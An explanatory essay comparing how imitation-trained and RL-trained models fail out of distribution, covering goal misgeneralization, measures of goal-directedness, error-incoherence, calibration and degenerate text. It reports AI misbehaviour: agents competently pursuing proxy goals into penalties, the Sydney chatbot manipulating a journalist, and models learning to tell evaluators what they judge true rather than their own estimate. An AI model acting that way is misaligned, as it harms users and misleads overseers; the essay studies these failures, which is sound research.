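# How imitation-trained and RL-trained models fail outside their training distribution: breakdown or competent pursuit of a wrong goal

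## Two kinds of training and two kinds of failure

Developers train machine-learning models on limited data, then use them in situations the data did not contain. A model may then stop behaving sensibly, or it may competently pursue a goal its designers did not want. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent.

The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in an order it does not know beforehand. During training, a scripted partner visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead kept the view normal and used a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided obstacles as well as before,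 but it followed its partner and was penalised repeatedly.

The sphere-visiting agent was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error with rewards. It failed both by breaking down and by competently pursuing a wrong goal. This only partly fits the common expectation that, in unfamiliar situations, RL-trained models will competently pursue wrong goals, while models trained to copy examples, the main alternative to RL, will break down.

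### What each method optimises

Imitation training gives a model inputs paired with outputs and adjusts the model until it finds those outputs probable. The outputs may be labels on images, the next word of a text, or the actions an expert took. For pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), training maximises the log-likelihood

log p(y₁ | x₁) + log p(y₂ | x₂) + … + log p(yₙ | xₙ),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y on input x. Supervised learning is another common name for this. When the outputs are an expert's actions, the usual term is behaviour cloning, and the trained rule for choosing actions is a policy.

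RL supplies no correct outputs. The model acts, the environment returns a number (the reward), and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The online primer *Agentic RL* gives the quantity to maximise as the expected cumulative reward, which one can write out as

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor that usually makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an average, and what it averages over matters a good deal. In RL the average runs over the situations that the policy's own actions bring about. The imitation sum runs over a fixed collection of situations, and in behaviour cloning somebody else's actions produced them.

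### Out of distribution

Both formulas concern training data, and a model is out of distribution (OOD) when its inputs or surroundings come from a different distribution than that data. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts such shifts into three types. In covariate shift the inputs change, in label shift the frequency of each answer changes, and in concept shift the relation between inputs and answers changes. For an agent, the way the world responds to its actions can also shift. Flipping the sphere-visiting agent's view changed what it saw, and giving it a new partner changed how its surroundings behaved.

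It is often hard to tell whether an input to a large language model is OOD, because the training text is so vast. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a toy model from scratch, letter by letter, on stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typos. The experimenters then added typos to a chosen percentage of the words, so they knew the size of the shift.

### Breakdown and goal misgeneralization

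In a breakdown, the model no longer does anything competent. Researchers call this capability misgeneralization or a capability generalization failure. In goal misgeneralization, the model stays competent out of distribution, but its behaviour serves a goal other than the intended one. "Goal" here describes behaviour. Shah and colleagues do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire anything, and researchers have proposed formal tests for when a model's behaviour warrants this description.

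The distinction goes back to 2019, when Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues warned in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* of a trained system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Mikulik, one of the co-authors, then proposed in *2-D Robustness* (2019) measuring robustness along two axes, capability and alignment, instead of with a single score. For some systems, Mikulik wrote, we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

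The scores in the sphere experiment show why a breakdown can be preferable to competent pursuit of a wrong goal. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. The agent that follows the misleading partner ends far below zero, because it navigates efficiently to the wrong spheres. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a capable agent with a wrong goal can steer into arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that breaks down risks only accidents caused by incompetence.

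The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates how rewarding those results will be. Better predictions should make breakdowns rarer, but if the reward estimate is systematically biased, they can make matters worse because the agent pursues the wrong goal more competently. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* conjectured, without data, that larger models might lose their capability failures while their alignment failures grew.

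Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about whether an image classifier that misreads a picture of a panda has a capability problem or an objective problem. Langosco and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in supervised learning. They are easier to separate in RL, where capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to understanding the reward. This difference can distort any count of failures, because an observer will readily attribute an agent's consistent mistake to a wrong goal but may classify an equally consistent mistake by a classifier as a simple error.

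### Why the two methods might fail differently

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI alignment solution highly performing reward free agents* argues that mistakes in a predictor's training data should mostly lead to wrong predictions rather than wrong goals, because nothing in the training drives the model towards a conflicting goal. The post contrasts this with RL, where a misaligned reward does drive the model towards such a goal.

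A more precise reason is that the imitator can reach states for which it has no examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that behaviour cloning measures a policy's errors in the states the expert visited, although the policy will have to act in the states it reaches by itself. One mistake can take it to a state the expert never visited, where it is more likely to err again, so the errors compound. If the policy departs from the expert with probability ε in the expert's states, and the task lasts T steps with a loss of at most 1 per step, the total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the bound allows 10 extra units of loss; if each mistake added one unit and had no further consequences, the expected extra would be 0.1. The bound is tight, meaning that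 some tasks do behave this badly. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also builds its worst case on unvisited states, where the learner has no information about what the expert would do.

RL does not have this gap during training. The policy receives rewards in the states its own actions lead to, including those that follow its mistakes, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward there. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues that this makes RL different in kind from supervised learning. RL responds to the instrumental value of outputs, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Supervised learning only improves the response to each individual input. Butlin concludes that RL-trained systems are agents and supervised ones are not. If that is right, it could help explain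 how an RL system might remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal.

These arguments are too weak to establish the expectation. The bound of Ross and colleagues measures how often an imitator departs from the expert, but says little about whether it will then break down or competently do something else. The lack of feedback also depends on how the data is collected. In DAGGER, the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, the learner runs, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner trains again with those answers added to the dataset. This is still imitation training. RL's advantage covers only the states that came up in training. The sphere-visiting agent never received a reward while its view was upside down, and it got stuck in that situation.

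### Why they might fail alike

Shah and colleagues describe misgeneralization in terms that apply to any training method, whether it scores the model by likelihood or by reward. Training picks a function by its score on the training data. Often two functions score equally well on that data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

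Their toy example of a flight-booking assistant shows that the problem can arise when a model learns by copying choices, without any rewards. The assistant studies flights that a user, Alice, booked in the past and looks for weights on cost, number of stops and night travel that reproduce her choices. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes expense, stops and night flights. In one training case she takes a non-stop night flight at a cost of 7 over a one-stop night flight at a cost of 4 and a one-stop day flight at a cost of 8. Her weights give the three flights −10, −12 and −13. The weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights, give them 9, 1 and 3. Both sets rank the flight she took highest, and both also reproduce the other training choice. An assistant that has learned the wrong set matches Alice's choices perfectly until it has to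 choose among flights where the number of stops no longer determines the ranking, and then it books the one she would like least.

Hubinger and colleagues had earlier described the same problem for RL. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Pursuing "reach the door" or "reach something red" earns the same reward until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Researchers call "reach something red" a proxy goal, meaning one that agrees with the intended goal during training but leads to different behavior later.

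*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a system that honestly reports its own best estimate, even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose a system answers questions about the weather, and its developers can check its answers about temperature but have no record of whether the sun shone. It might learn to report its own best estimate, or it might learn to give the answer its evaluators would judge true, which works equally well wherever they can check. The theorem also applies to systems that are not agents, but it does not show how often either training method goes wrong.

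The word "agent" may account for part of the expectation. Researchers were already calling RL-trained policies "agents" by 1995, before deep learning, and they did not choose the word after studying which methods produce goal-directed computation. Turner, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, compares the habit to a detective who starts calling one of the suspects "criminal". Pretraining and RL both update a network's weights, and Turner asks why one kind of update should produce planning and the other should not. Turner still leans towards thinking that RL combines a pretrained model's abilities into the pursuit of goals, but regards the question as open. This criticism does not undermine Butlin's argument, which rests on what the training signal responds to and not on the word "agent". However, Butlin's argument does not settle whether that sensitivity carries over to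 situations outside training.

Models trained to imitate human text also have goals in their training data, because people pursue goals in what they write. A model that predicts people well in a new setting may need to infer what someone with those goals would do there. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a forum post that pairs each training method with a typical form of misbehaviour, links imitation to "all the vices of humanity". Its main example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which according to the post had no RL training and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Sydney's behaviour was bad, but it was fluent and recognisable rather than a breakdown.

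### The table to fill

Crossing training method with failure type gives four cells. Each entry below gives what the expectation predicts, followed by a case or a mechanism.

| | Imitation training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown** | Expected. A cloned policy slips off the expert's path into states for which it has no examples. | Not expected. The sphere-visiting agent gets stuck under a flipped view. |
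| **Goal misgeneralization** | Not expected. The language model Gopher asks "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2. | Expected. The sphere-visiting agent follows a misleading partner into penalties. |

Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, which had no RL training, ten worked examples that each contained exactly two unknown variables. When given a sum with no unknowns, the model still produced a question for the user before answering, as if the task required at least one question.

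Both kinds of training produce both kinds of failure, so the expectation can only be that goal misgeneralization should make up a larger share of failures in RL-trained models than in imitation-trained ones. This doesn't depend on which method fails more often. Models trained by one method could fail rarely, for example, but pursue a wrong goal in nearly all of those failures.

Developers train today's language models by both imitation and RL. They first pretrain a model by imitation, to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation of chosen example responses, followed by RL, often with rewards learned from human preferences. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the result as still a next-token predictor, but one whose output distribution the later stages have changed. Developers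 can use the same preference data for either method. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* begins with the puzzle that fine-tuning works best when developers first train a reward model on such data and then run RL against it, although maximising likelihood on the data directly would lose less information.

Imitation training can also pass on behaviour learned through RL. *Four LLM loss functions* argues in its discussion that SFT on transcripts from a ruthlessly optimising RL-trained model can produce another ruthless optimiser, even though SFT is mathematically pure imitation.

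When a model is trained in several stages, an input can also be familiar from one stage and unfamiliar from another. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses each stage separately and counts an input as out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under the data of any stage that matters for the task. A coding request in an odd format, for example, may resemble the pretraining text but not the supervised fine-tuning examples. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, though it may well have had the knowledge to carry it out.

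## How a wrong goal is told apart from a breakdown

In the sphere experiment, the two failures were easy to tell apart by eye, but many failures are harder to classify. An agent may walk in circles indefinitely, or a language model may give the same wrong answer every time someone repeats the question. Both behave regularly, but regular behaviour need not serve a goal. Researchers use several measures to distinguish a wrong goal from a breakdown, and the same behaviour can count as either depending on the measure.

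### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when this helps to predict its behaviour. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's motion better than a supposed wish to reach the ground, which would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go is simple to state.

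Their test compares two explanations of what a system did. A "device" follows a rule that maps observations to actions. An "agent" acts, more or less well, to maximise some reward function. Langosco and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition of goal misgeneralization. For a trajectory τ, meaning the sequence of situations and actions, they calculate

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

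p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d).

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. The priors η_agt and η_dev measure how plausible each reward function or device was before anyone saw the behaviour. The other terms give the probability that a system pursuing R, or following rule d, would produce τ. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. If the reward is low and p_dev(τ) is greater on average, the policy has broken down.

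Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Behaviour | As agent | As device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
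| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old position is millions of times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. Neither explanation fits the random path well, but the device explanation fits it slightly better. The policy that always finds the goal and the one that goes to the wrong place both score 0.9999, so only the low reward shows that the second policy's goal is wrong.

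The experiment is an easy test of the definition, because Langosco and colleagues generated these paths by rule instead of taking them from trained policies, whose failures may be less clear-cut. For example, the "breakdown" path moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses a memorised route, which it then follows.

Orseau and colleagues had earlier tested harder cases. A system that runs in circles for 25 steps scores 18.01 as a device and 37.48 as an agent, so it counts as a device, although its behaviour is regular. A system that turns whenever it meets a wall also counts as a device, even though an observer might say it wants to avoid walls. A system that moves at random for 100 steps is probably a device too (0.92). But a system that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counts as an agent. The device category therefore includes both fixed habits and random behaviour,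 and a system can count as an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently.

The result also depends on the priors. In one example, the system heads for a magenta balloon, then turns and goes to a green one. If agents must keep a single goal, the path scores 92.14 as an agent and 64.49 as a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent score for the same path falls to 30.30 and the classification changes.

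Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The test is even harder to apply to language models because there is no agreed list of the goals they might have.

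*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier comparison with devices and measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction based on a desire for cheese gives the mouse's choices an average log-probability of −0.50. A coin flip gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese or always avoids it scores the maximum of 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

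This score depends on which variables the goal may concern. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so an agent jammed against a wall and forever pressing "up" would look perfectly directed at pressing "up". MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over outcomes, and consider it uninformative to score a language model against the text it produces. The score also depends on the situations in which it is measured. Two nearly identical policies can receive very different scores if one early difference leads them into different parts of the environment, which makes the measure awkward for studying failures out of distribution.

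### The behavioural test

Shah and colleagues give a definition that doesn't use priors. They call a model capable of a task in a new setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with training it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or fine-tuning on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. In their examples, they also want the other task to be non-trivial and the model's score on it to be near-optimal.

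Shah and colleagues add to Langosco and colleagues' definition the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task, and this can change how a failure is classified. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch medicine from one cupboard and still goes there efficiently after someone moves the medicine. If a small amount of tuning would not enable it to recognise the medicine elsewhere, this is a capability failure under the behavioural test but goal misgeneralization under the agents-and-devices test. Shah and colleagues think their condition picks out the worrying cases more precisely. That is debatable, since the damage a robot can do on the way to the wrong cupboard depends on how well it pursues the wrong goal, not on whether it could have pursued the right one.

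It is also unclear how much tuning counts as "quick," a question Shah and colleagues call thorny. For the flight-booking assistant, they assume that tuning means changing its three weights. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because tuning can put all the weight on cost, but not of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none of its three features records that. A large neural network has no such short list of settings, so researchers who allow different amounts of tuning may disagree about what it can do.

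The definition also depends on the word "non-trivial" but sets no threshold for it. The sphere-visiting agent that got stuck near the top of the map was very good at staying there, so the definition could count staying there as its goal, though hardly anyone would. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness has to deal with this problem, since one can always invent a utility function that fits a policy's behaviour exactly.

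The behavioural test applies to any learning system, so Shah and colleagues also use it on image classifiers. One classifier from earlier work learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf had snow around it, and it then labelled any picture with snow "wolf". Shah and colleagues interpret this as the misgeneralized goal of detecting snow. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to label a picture "malignant" when a ruler appeared in it, and they interpret this the same way. But "if there is snow, label it wolf" is also the sort of simple rule that defines a device.

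Both tests rely on behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone is not enough, because a system that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate mazes presented as text. Its share of optimal moves fell as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, but reflecting or rotating a maze made no significant difference.

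The researchers then placed a useless key in some mazes. In mazes with no door to open, the model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the destination in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. This behaviour could be called either a weak proxy goal of collecting keys or distraction.

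Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including approximate positions for the model and its destination, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. A move that looks senseless in the real maze may therefore be reasonable given the model's mistaken map. Such evidence could distinguish a wrong goal from a mistaken map, but it requires access to the model's internals, and this study covers one model in a simple environment.

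### Error-incoherence

Another approach leaves goals aside and measures how much a model's mistakes vary when it attempts the same task repeatedly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the standard statistical decomposition

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, over a set of questions q₁ to q_N:

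error-incoherence = Σᵢ variance(qᵢ) / Σᵢ error(qᵢ).

The result ranges from 0, when the model never departs from its average answer, to 1, when all of its error is inconsistent. Statisticians usually estimate variance by retraining a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model and usually sample at least 30 answers to each question, in some tasks also changing the worked examples in the prompt. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong goal and variance with behaviour that serves no goal. Critics dispute applying this interpretation to reasoning models.

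Squared error makes the calculation easy to follow. Let y be a list with a 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, let f be the probabilities the model gives to the options on one attempt, and let f̄ be their average over attempts. Then

E‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + E‖f − f̄‖²,

where the first term on the right is bias² and the second is variance. On a question with four options whose correct answer is A, y is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model simply picks an option, f has a 1 for that option and 0 elsewhere. The table works out five ways of answering.

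| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random from all four options | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Gives each option 25% on every attempt | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random from B, C and D | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Picks A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the average answer is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and bias² is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The squared distance from the average is also 0.02 on nine attempts in ten, and it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 on the tenth. The variance is therefore 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, which is nine tenths of the total error of 0.2.

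If a model only ever picks A, the correct answer, or B, its error-incoherence on this question is the probability that it picks A. Improving the model therefore raises the score, and the model that is nearly always right scores highest, well above the two that guess at random. Because a high score does not show that a model behaves chaotically, one also has to look at its error rate.

A low score does not show that a model has a goal either. A model that always answers B may be steering towards B, but it may instead have learned a false fact or a habit of choosing the second option. The model that gives each option 25% every time also scores 0, yet it appears to know nothing. The system that runs in circles would score 0 if it ran the same circle on every attempt, although the agents-and-devices test classifies it as a device.

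Pooling questions can hide such differences because the formula adds up the variances and errors before dividing, so questions with large errors dominate. If a model always answers B on one question and follows the pattern in the last row on another, its error-incoherence over the two is 0.18 / 2.2, or about 0.08, even though its mistakes on the second question are almost entirely inconsistent.

The choice of error formula also matters. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a formula based on cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the model made the correct answer, and find qualitatively similar results with squared error. They do not calculate error-incoherence from the count of right and wrong answers. With that count, a model whose usual answer is wrong can only be right by departing from it, so variance sometimes reduces the error and is then no longer a share of the total.

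Measuring bias also requires a target to compare the model's output with, so Hägele and colleagues mostly use multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. For the coding tasks, they record which tests the model's code passes. For open-ended safety questions, they report only how much the answers vary. The choice of what to record can change the result. For example, if an agent always goes to the same wrong corner of a maze but takes a different route each time, its variance is high if one scores the route and zero if one scores the destination.

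### Calibration error

For models that state probabilities, researchers often measure calibration, meaning how well those probabilities match the frequency of correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and calculates

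ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|,

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can have an ECE of zero if it ignores its input and always gives the overall frequency of each class. In an example from *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event has an expected error of at least 1/3, while one who always reports 0.5 has an error that shrinks towards zero as the number of forecasts grows. A model that gives base rates on unfamiliar inputs may therefore look well calibrated even though it has stopped using those inputs.

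ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the predictions. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two equally common inputs, where the correct label is always 0 for one and always 1 for the other. Predicting 0.5 for both gives a calibration error of zero. Moving the predictions slightly closer to the correct labels, to 0.49 and 0.51, raises the error to 0.49 if one treats each prediction separately. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, avoids this problem. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), it is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

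In language models, too, better calibration doesn't always mean greater competence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' confidence with their accuracy on filling gaps in proofs. None was well calibrated, and most were badly overconfident. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was among the best calibrated, but it was right only 41% of the time.

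Two models can also have the same error-incoherence but very different expected calibration error (ECE). On a large set of four-option questions whose correct letters are evenly spread, a model that gives every option 25% is right a quarter of the time and has an ECE of 0. A model that always answers B with full confidence is also right a quarter of the time, but its ECE is 0.75. Both have an error-incoherence of 0. We can't tell from either measure whether the model that always answers B has a goal.

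Calibration is also hard to compare across training methods. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) warns that language models' stated confidence can remain poorly calibrated after instruction tuning or RL. If an RL-trained model is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, researchers therefore have to check whether it was already overconfident on familiar ones before blaming the distribution shift. Measuring calibration error also requires a confidence score and a way to mark each answer right or wrong. Open-ended writing often provides neither, because many different answers may be acceptable.

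### Coherence graders

For open-ended answers, researchers often give a second language model the question, the answer and a description of what counts as coherent, and have it score the answer. This method is inexpensive and works on almost any text. It can catch gibberish, endless repetition and replies unrelated to the question, which are the most obvious signs that a language model has broken down.

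But a model could write a coherent, well-argued answer to every question without pursuing any goal from one conversation to the next. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that scores AI agents separately on coherence and purpose. The coherence score covers whether a system's reasoning is rational and internally consistent. The purpose score covers whether the system forms a stable goal and keeps to it when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it.

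The grader's instructions also matter. When a user wants to know 6 + 2, Gopher's reply "What's 6?" is fluent but makes little sense. A grader told to check fluency would pass it, but one told to check whether the reply makes sense might not. For reasons like this, Hägele and colleagues avoided language-model judges in their main measurements and preferred tasks where error is well defined and comparable between models.

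Researchers who study harmful behaviour after fine-tuning often discard answers with low coherence scores before counting the harmful ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are gibberish and 12 are coherent and harmful. Harmful answers make up 12% of the total but 20% of the 60 left after filtering. The filtered figure leaves out the 40 breakdowns, so researchers also need the number of discarded answers to compare the two kinds of failure.

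## What predictors output on unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier returns one output for each input, so its mistakes can't lead it into new situations the way a cloned policy's mistakes can. This makes classifiers a clean test of whether imitation-trained models break down on unfamiliar inputs. Many researchers have assumed that these models do break down, and that their answers become erratic while their confidence stays high. Early language models seemed to support this view because they lapsed into repetition or gibberish.

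### Overconfidence and degenerate text

Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016 that classifiers tend to be less confident on out-of-distribution inputs than on familiar ones, so low confidence is a useful sign of an unfamiliar input. The belief that classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar inputs rests on some striking cases. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that image classifiers can label unrecognisable pictures with high confidence, and Hein and colleagues explained in 2019 why a common type of network can be very confident far from its training data. Some of these cases came from inputs that researchers had built to mislead the network.

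Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, note that some image classifiers are severely overconfident and others are well calibrated. Developers who care mainly about accuracy often keep training a classifier after its loss on held-out data has begun to rise, while language-model developers watch that loss closely and stop earlier. On this account, much of the overconfidence in classifiers comes from training them for too long, not from imitation training as such.

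In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 Large the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation, the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. When they instead drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, it wrote about "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

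Both failures are self-reinforcing. Each time a phrase repeats, the model assigns a higher probability to repeating it again, and this held for the vast majority of phrases tested, even random ones. Random sampling starts to fail because tens of thousands of tokens are individually improbable but together get sampled too often. After one odd token, the model is continuing a text unlike those it was trained on, much as one mistake takes a cloned policy away from the states the expert visited.

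Holtzman and colleagues largely avoided both problems without retraining the model by using nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the most probable tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, the method draws from those three and ignores the rest. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, argued that the likelihood objective itself leads models to give too much probability to repeats and common words. They reduced repetition by adding a training penalty for such tokens.

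More recent reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, still repeat themselves. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), open reasoning models often loop at low temperature, a setting that favours the most probable tokens. Larger models loop less, and models trained to imitate a teacher model's output loop often even when the teacher rarely does. This fits the expectation that imitators break down, although they are usually also smaller than their teachers, so size may contribute.

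The same study reproduced looping in a toy graph-navigation task. When the step that made progress was hard to learn and a step that led in a circle was easy, the model learned to put more probability on the easy step as a fallback, and it got stuck in a loop. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but the output remained much longer than necessary because the model still had not learned the right step.

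### The best constant guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more general fallback. As inputs move away from the training data, a network's outputs tend to drift towards one fixed value. That value is close to the best guess a model could make without looking at the input at all, which the researchers call the optimal constant solution:

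f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

Here y₁ to y_N are the training labels and L is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. The formula does not include the inputs, so f* is the same for every input.

The best constant guess depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the frequency of each label in the training data, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten digits would give each digit a probability of 10%. With mean squared error, it is the average training label. With Gaussian negative log-likelihood, the third loss tested, a model predicts both a value and its uncertainty, and the best constant guess is the mean and spread of all the training labels.

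The researchers trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. They then tested the networks on shifted inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from patients in other countries. To measure the size of each shift, they trained a small model to distinguish the new inputs from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant it could not tell them apart, and a score of 1 meant it did so perfectly. For all three losses, larger shifts generally brought the outputs closer to the best constant guess. The Amazon result is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers kept only the shifted reviews that the model misclassified, and models are often less certain about such cases anyway.

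The drift occurs because the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. Training fits the weights to the few directions in which the training data's signals mostly lie. An unfamiliar input's signal lies more in other directions, so less of it gets through each layer. By the last layers, the biases, which are the same for every input, dominate. When the researchers calculated what the biases alone would produce, the result closely matched the best constant guess.

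Researchers observed the shrinking signal in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and proved a version of it for simplified networks. The models that predict a margin of uncertainty are evidence against the simpler explanation that outputs just get smaller. Smaller outputs would also make a classifier's probabilities more even, but the margin these models predicted grew as the inputs became stranger.

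The drift toward the best constant guess has exceptions. A digit classifier's outputs moved further from that guess when the researchers used adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead a network. The signal inside the network grew instead of shrinking, perhaps because the alterations lined up with the weights. Another network, trained to estimate people's ages, drifted as expected on blurred photographs but predicted higher ages when the researchers added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, it kept applying a misleading cue instead of falling back on a constant guess, like the classifier that labelled snowy pictures "wolf".

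Whether the fallback is cautious depends on what the model learned to predict. Kang, Setlur and colleagues set up a task in which a model earns +1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They trained one network to predict the reward for each option and chose the option with the highest prediction. Naming a class at random earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so a network that falls back on predicting the average reward for each option will favour abstaining. The reward-predicting network did abstain more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier, trained only to name the class, almost never abstained and fell further behind as noise increased, although the two had scored about the same on familiar images.

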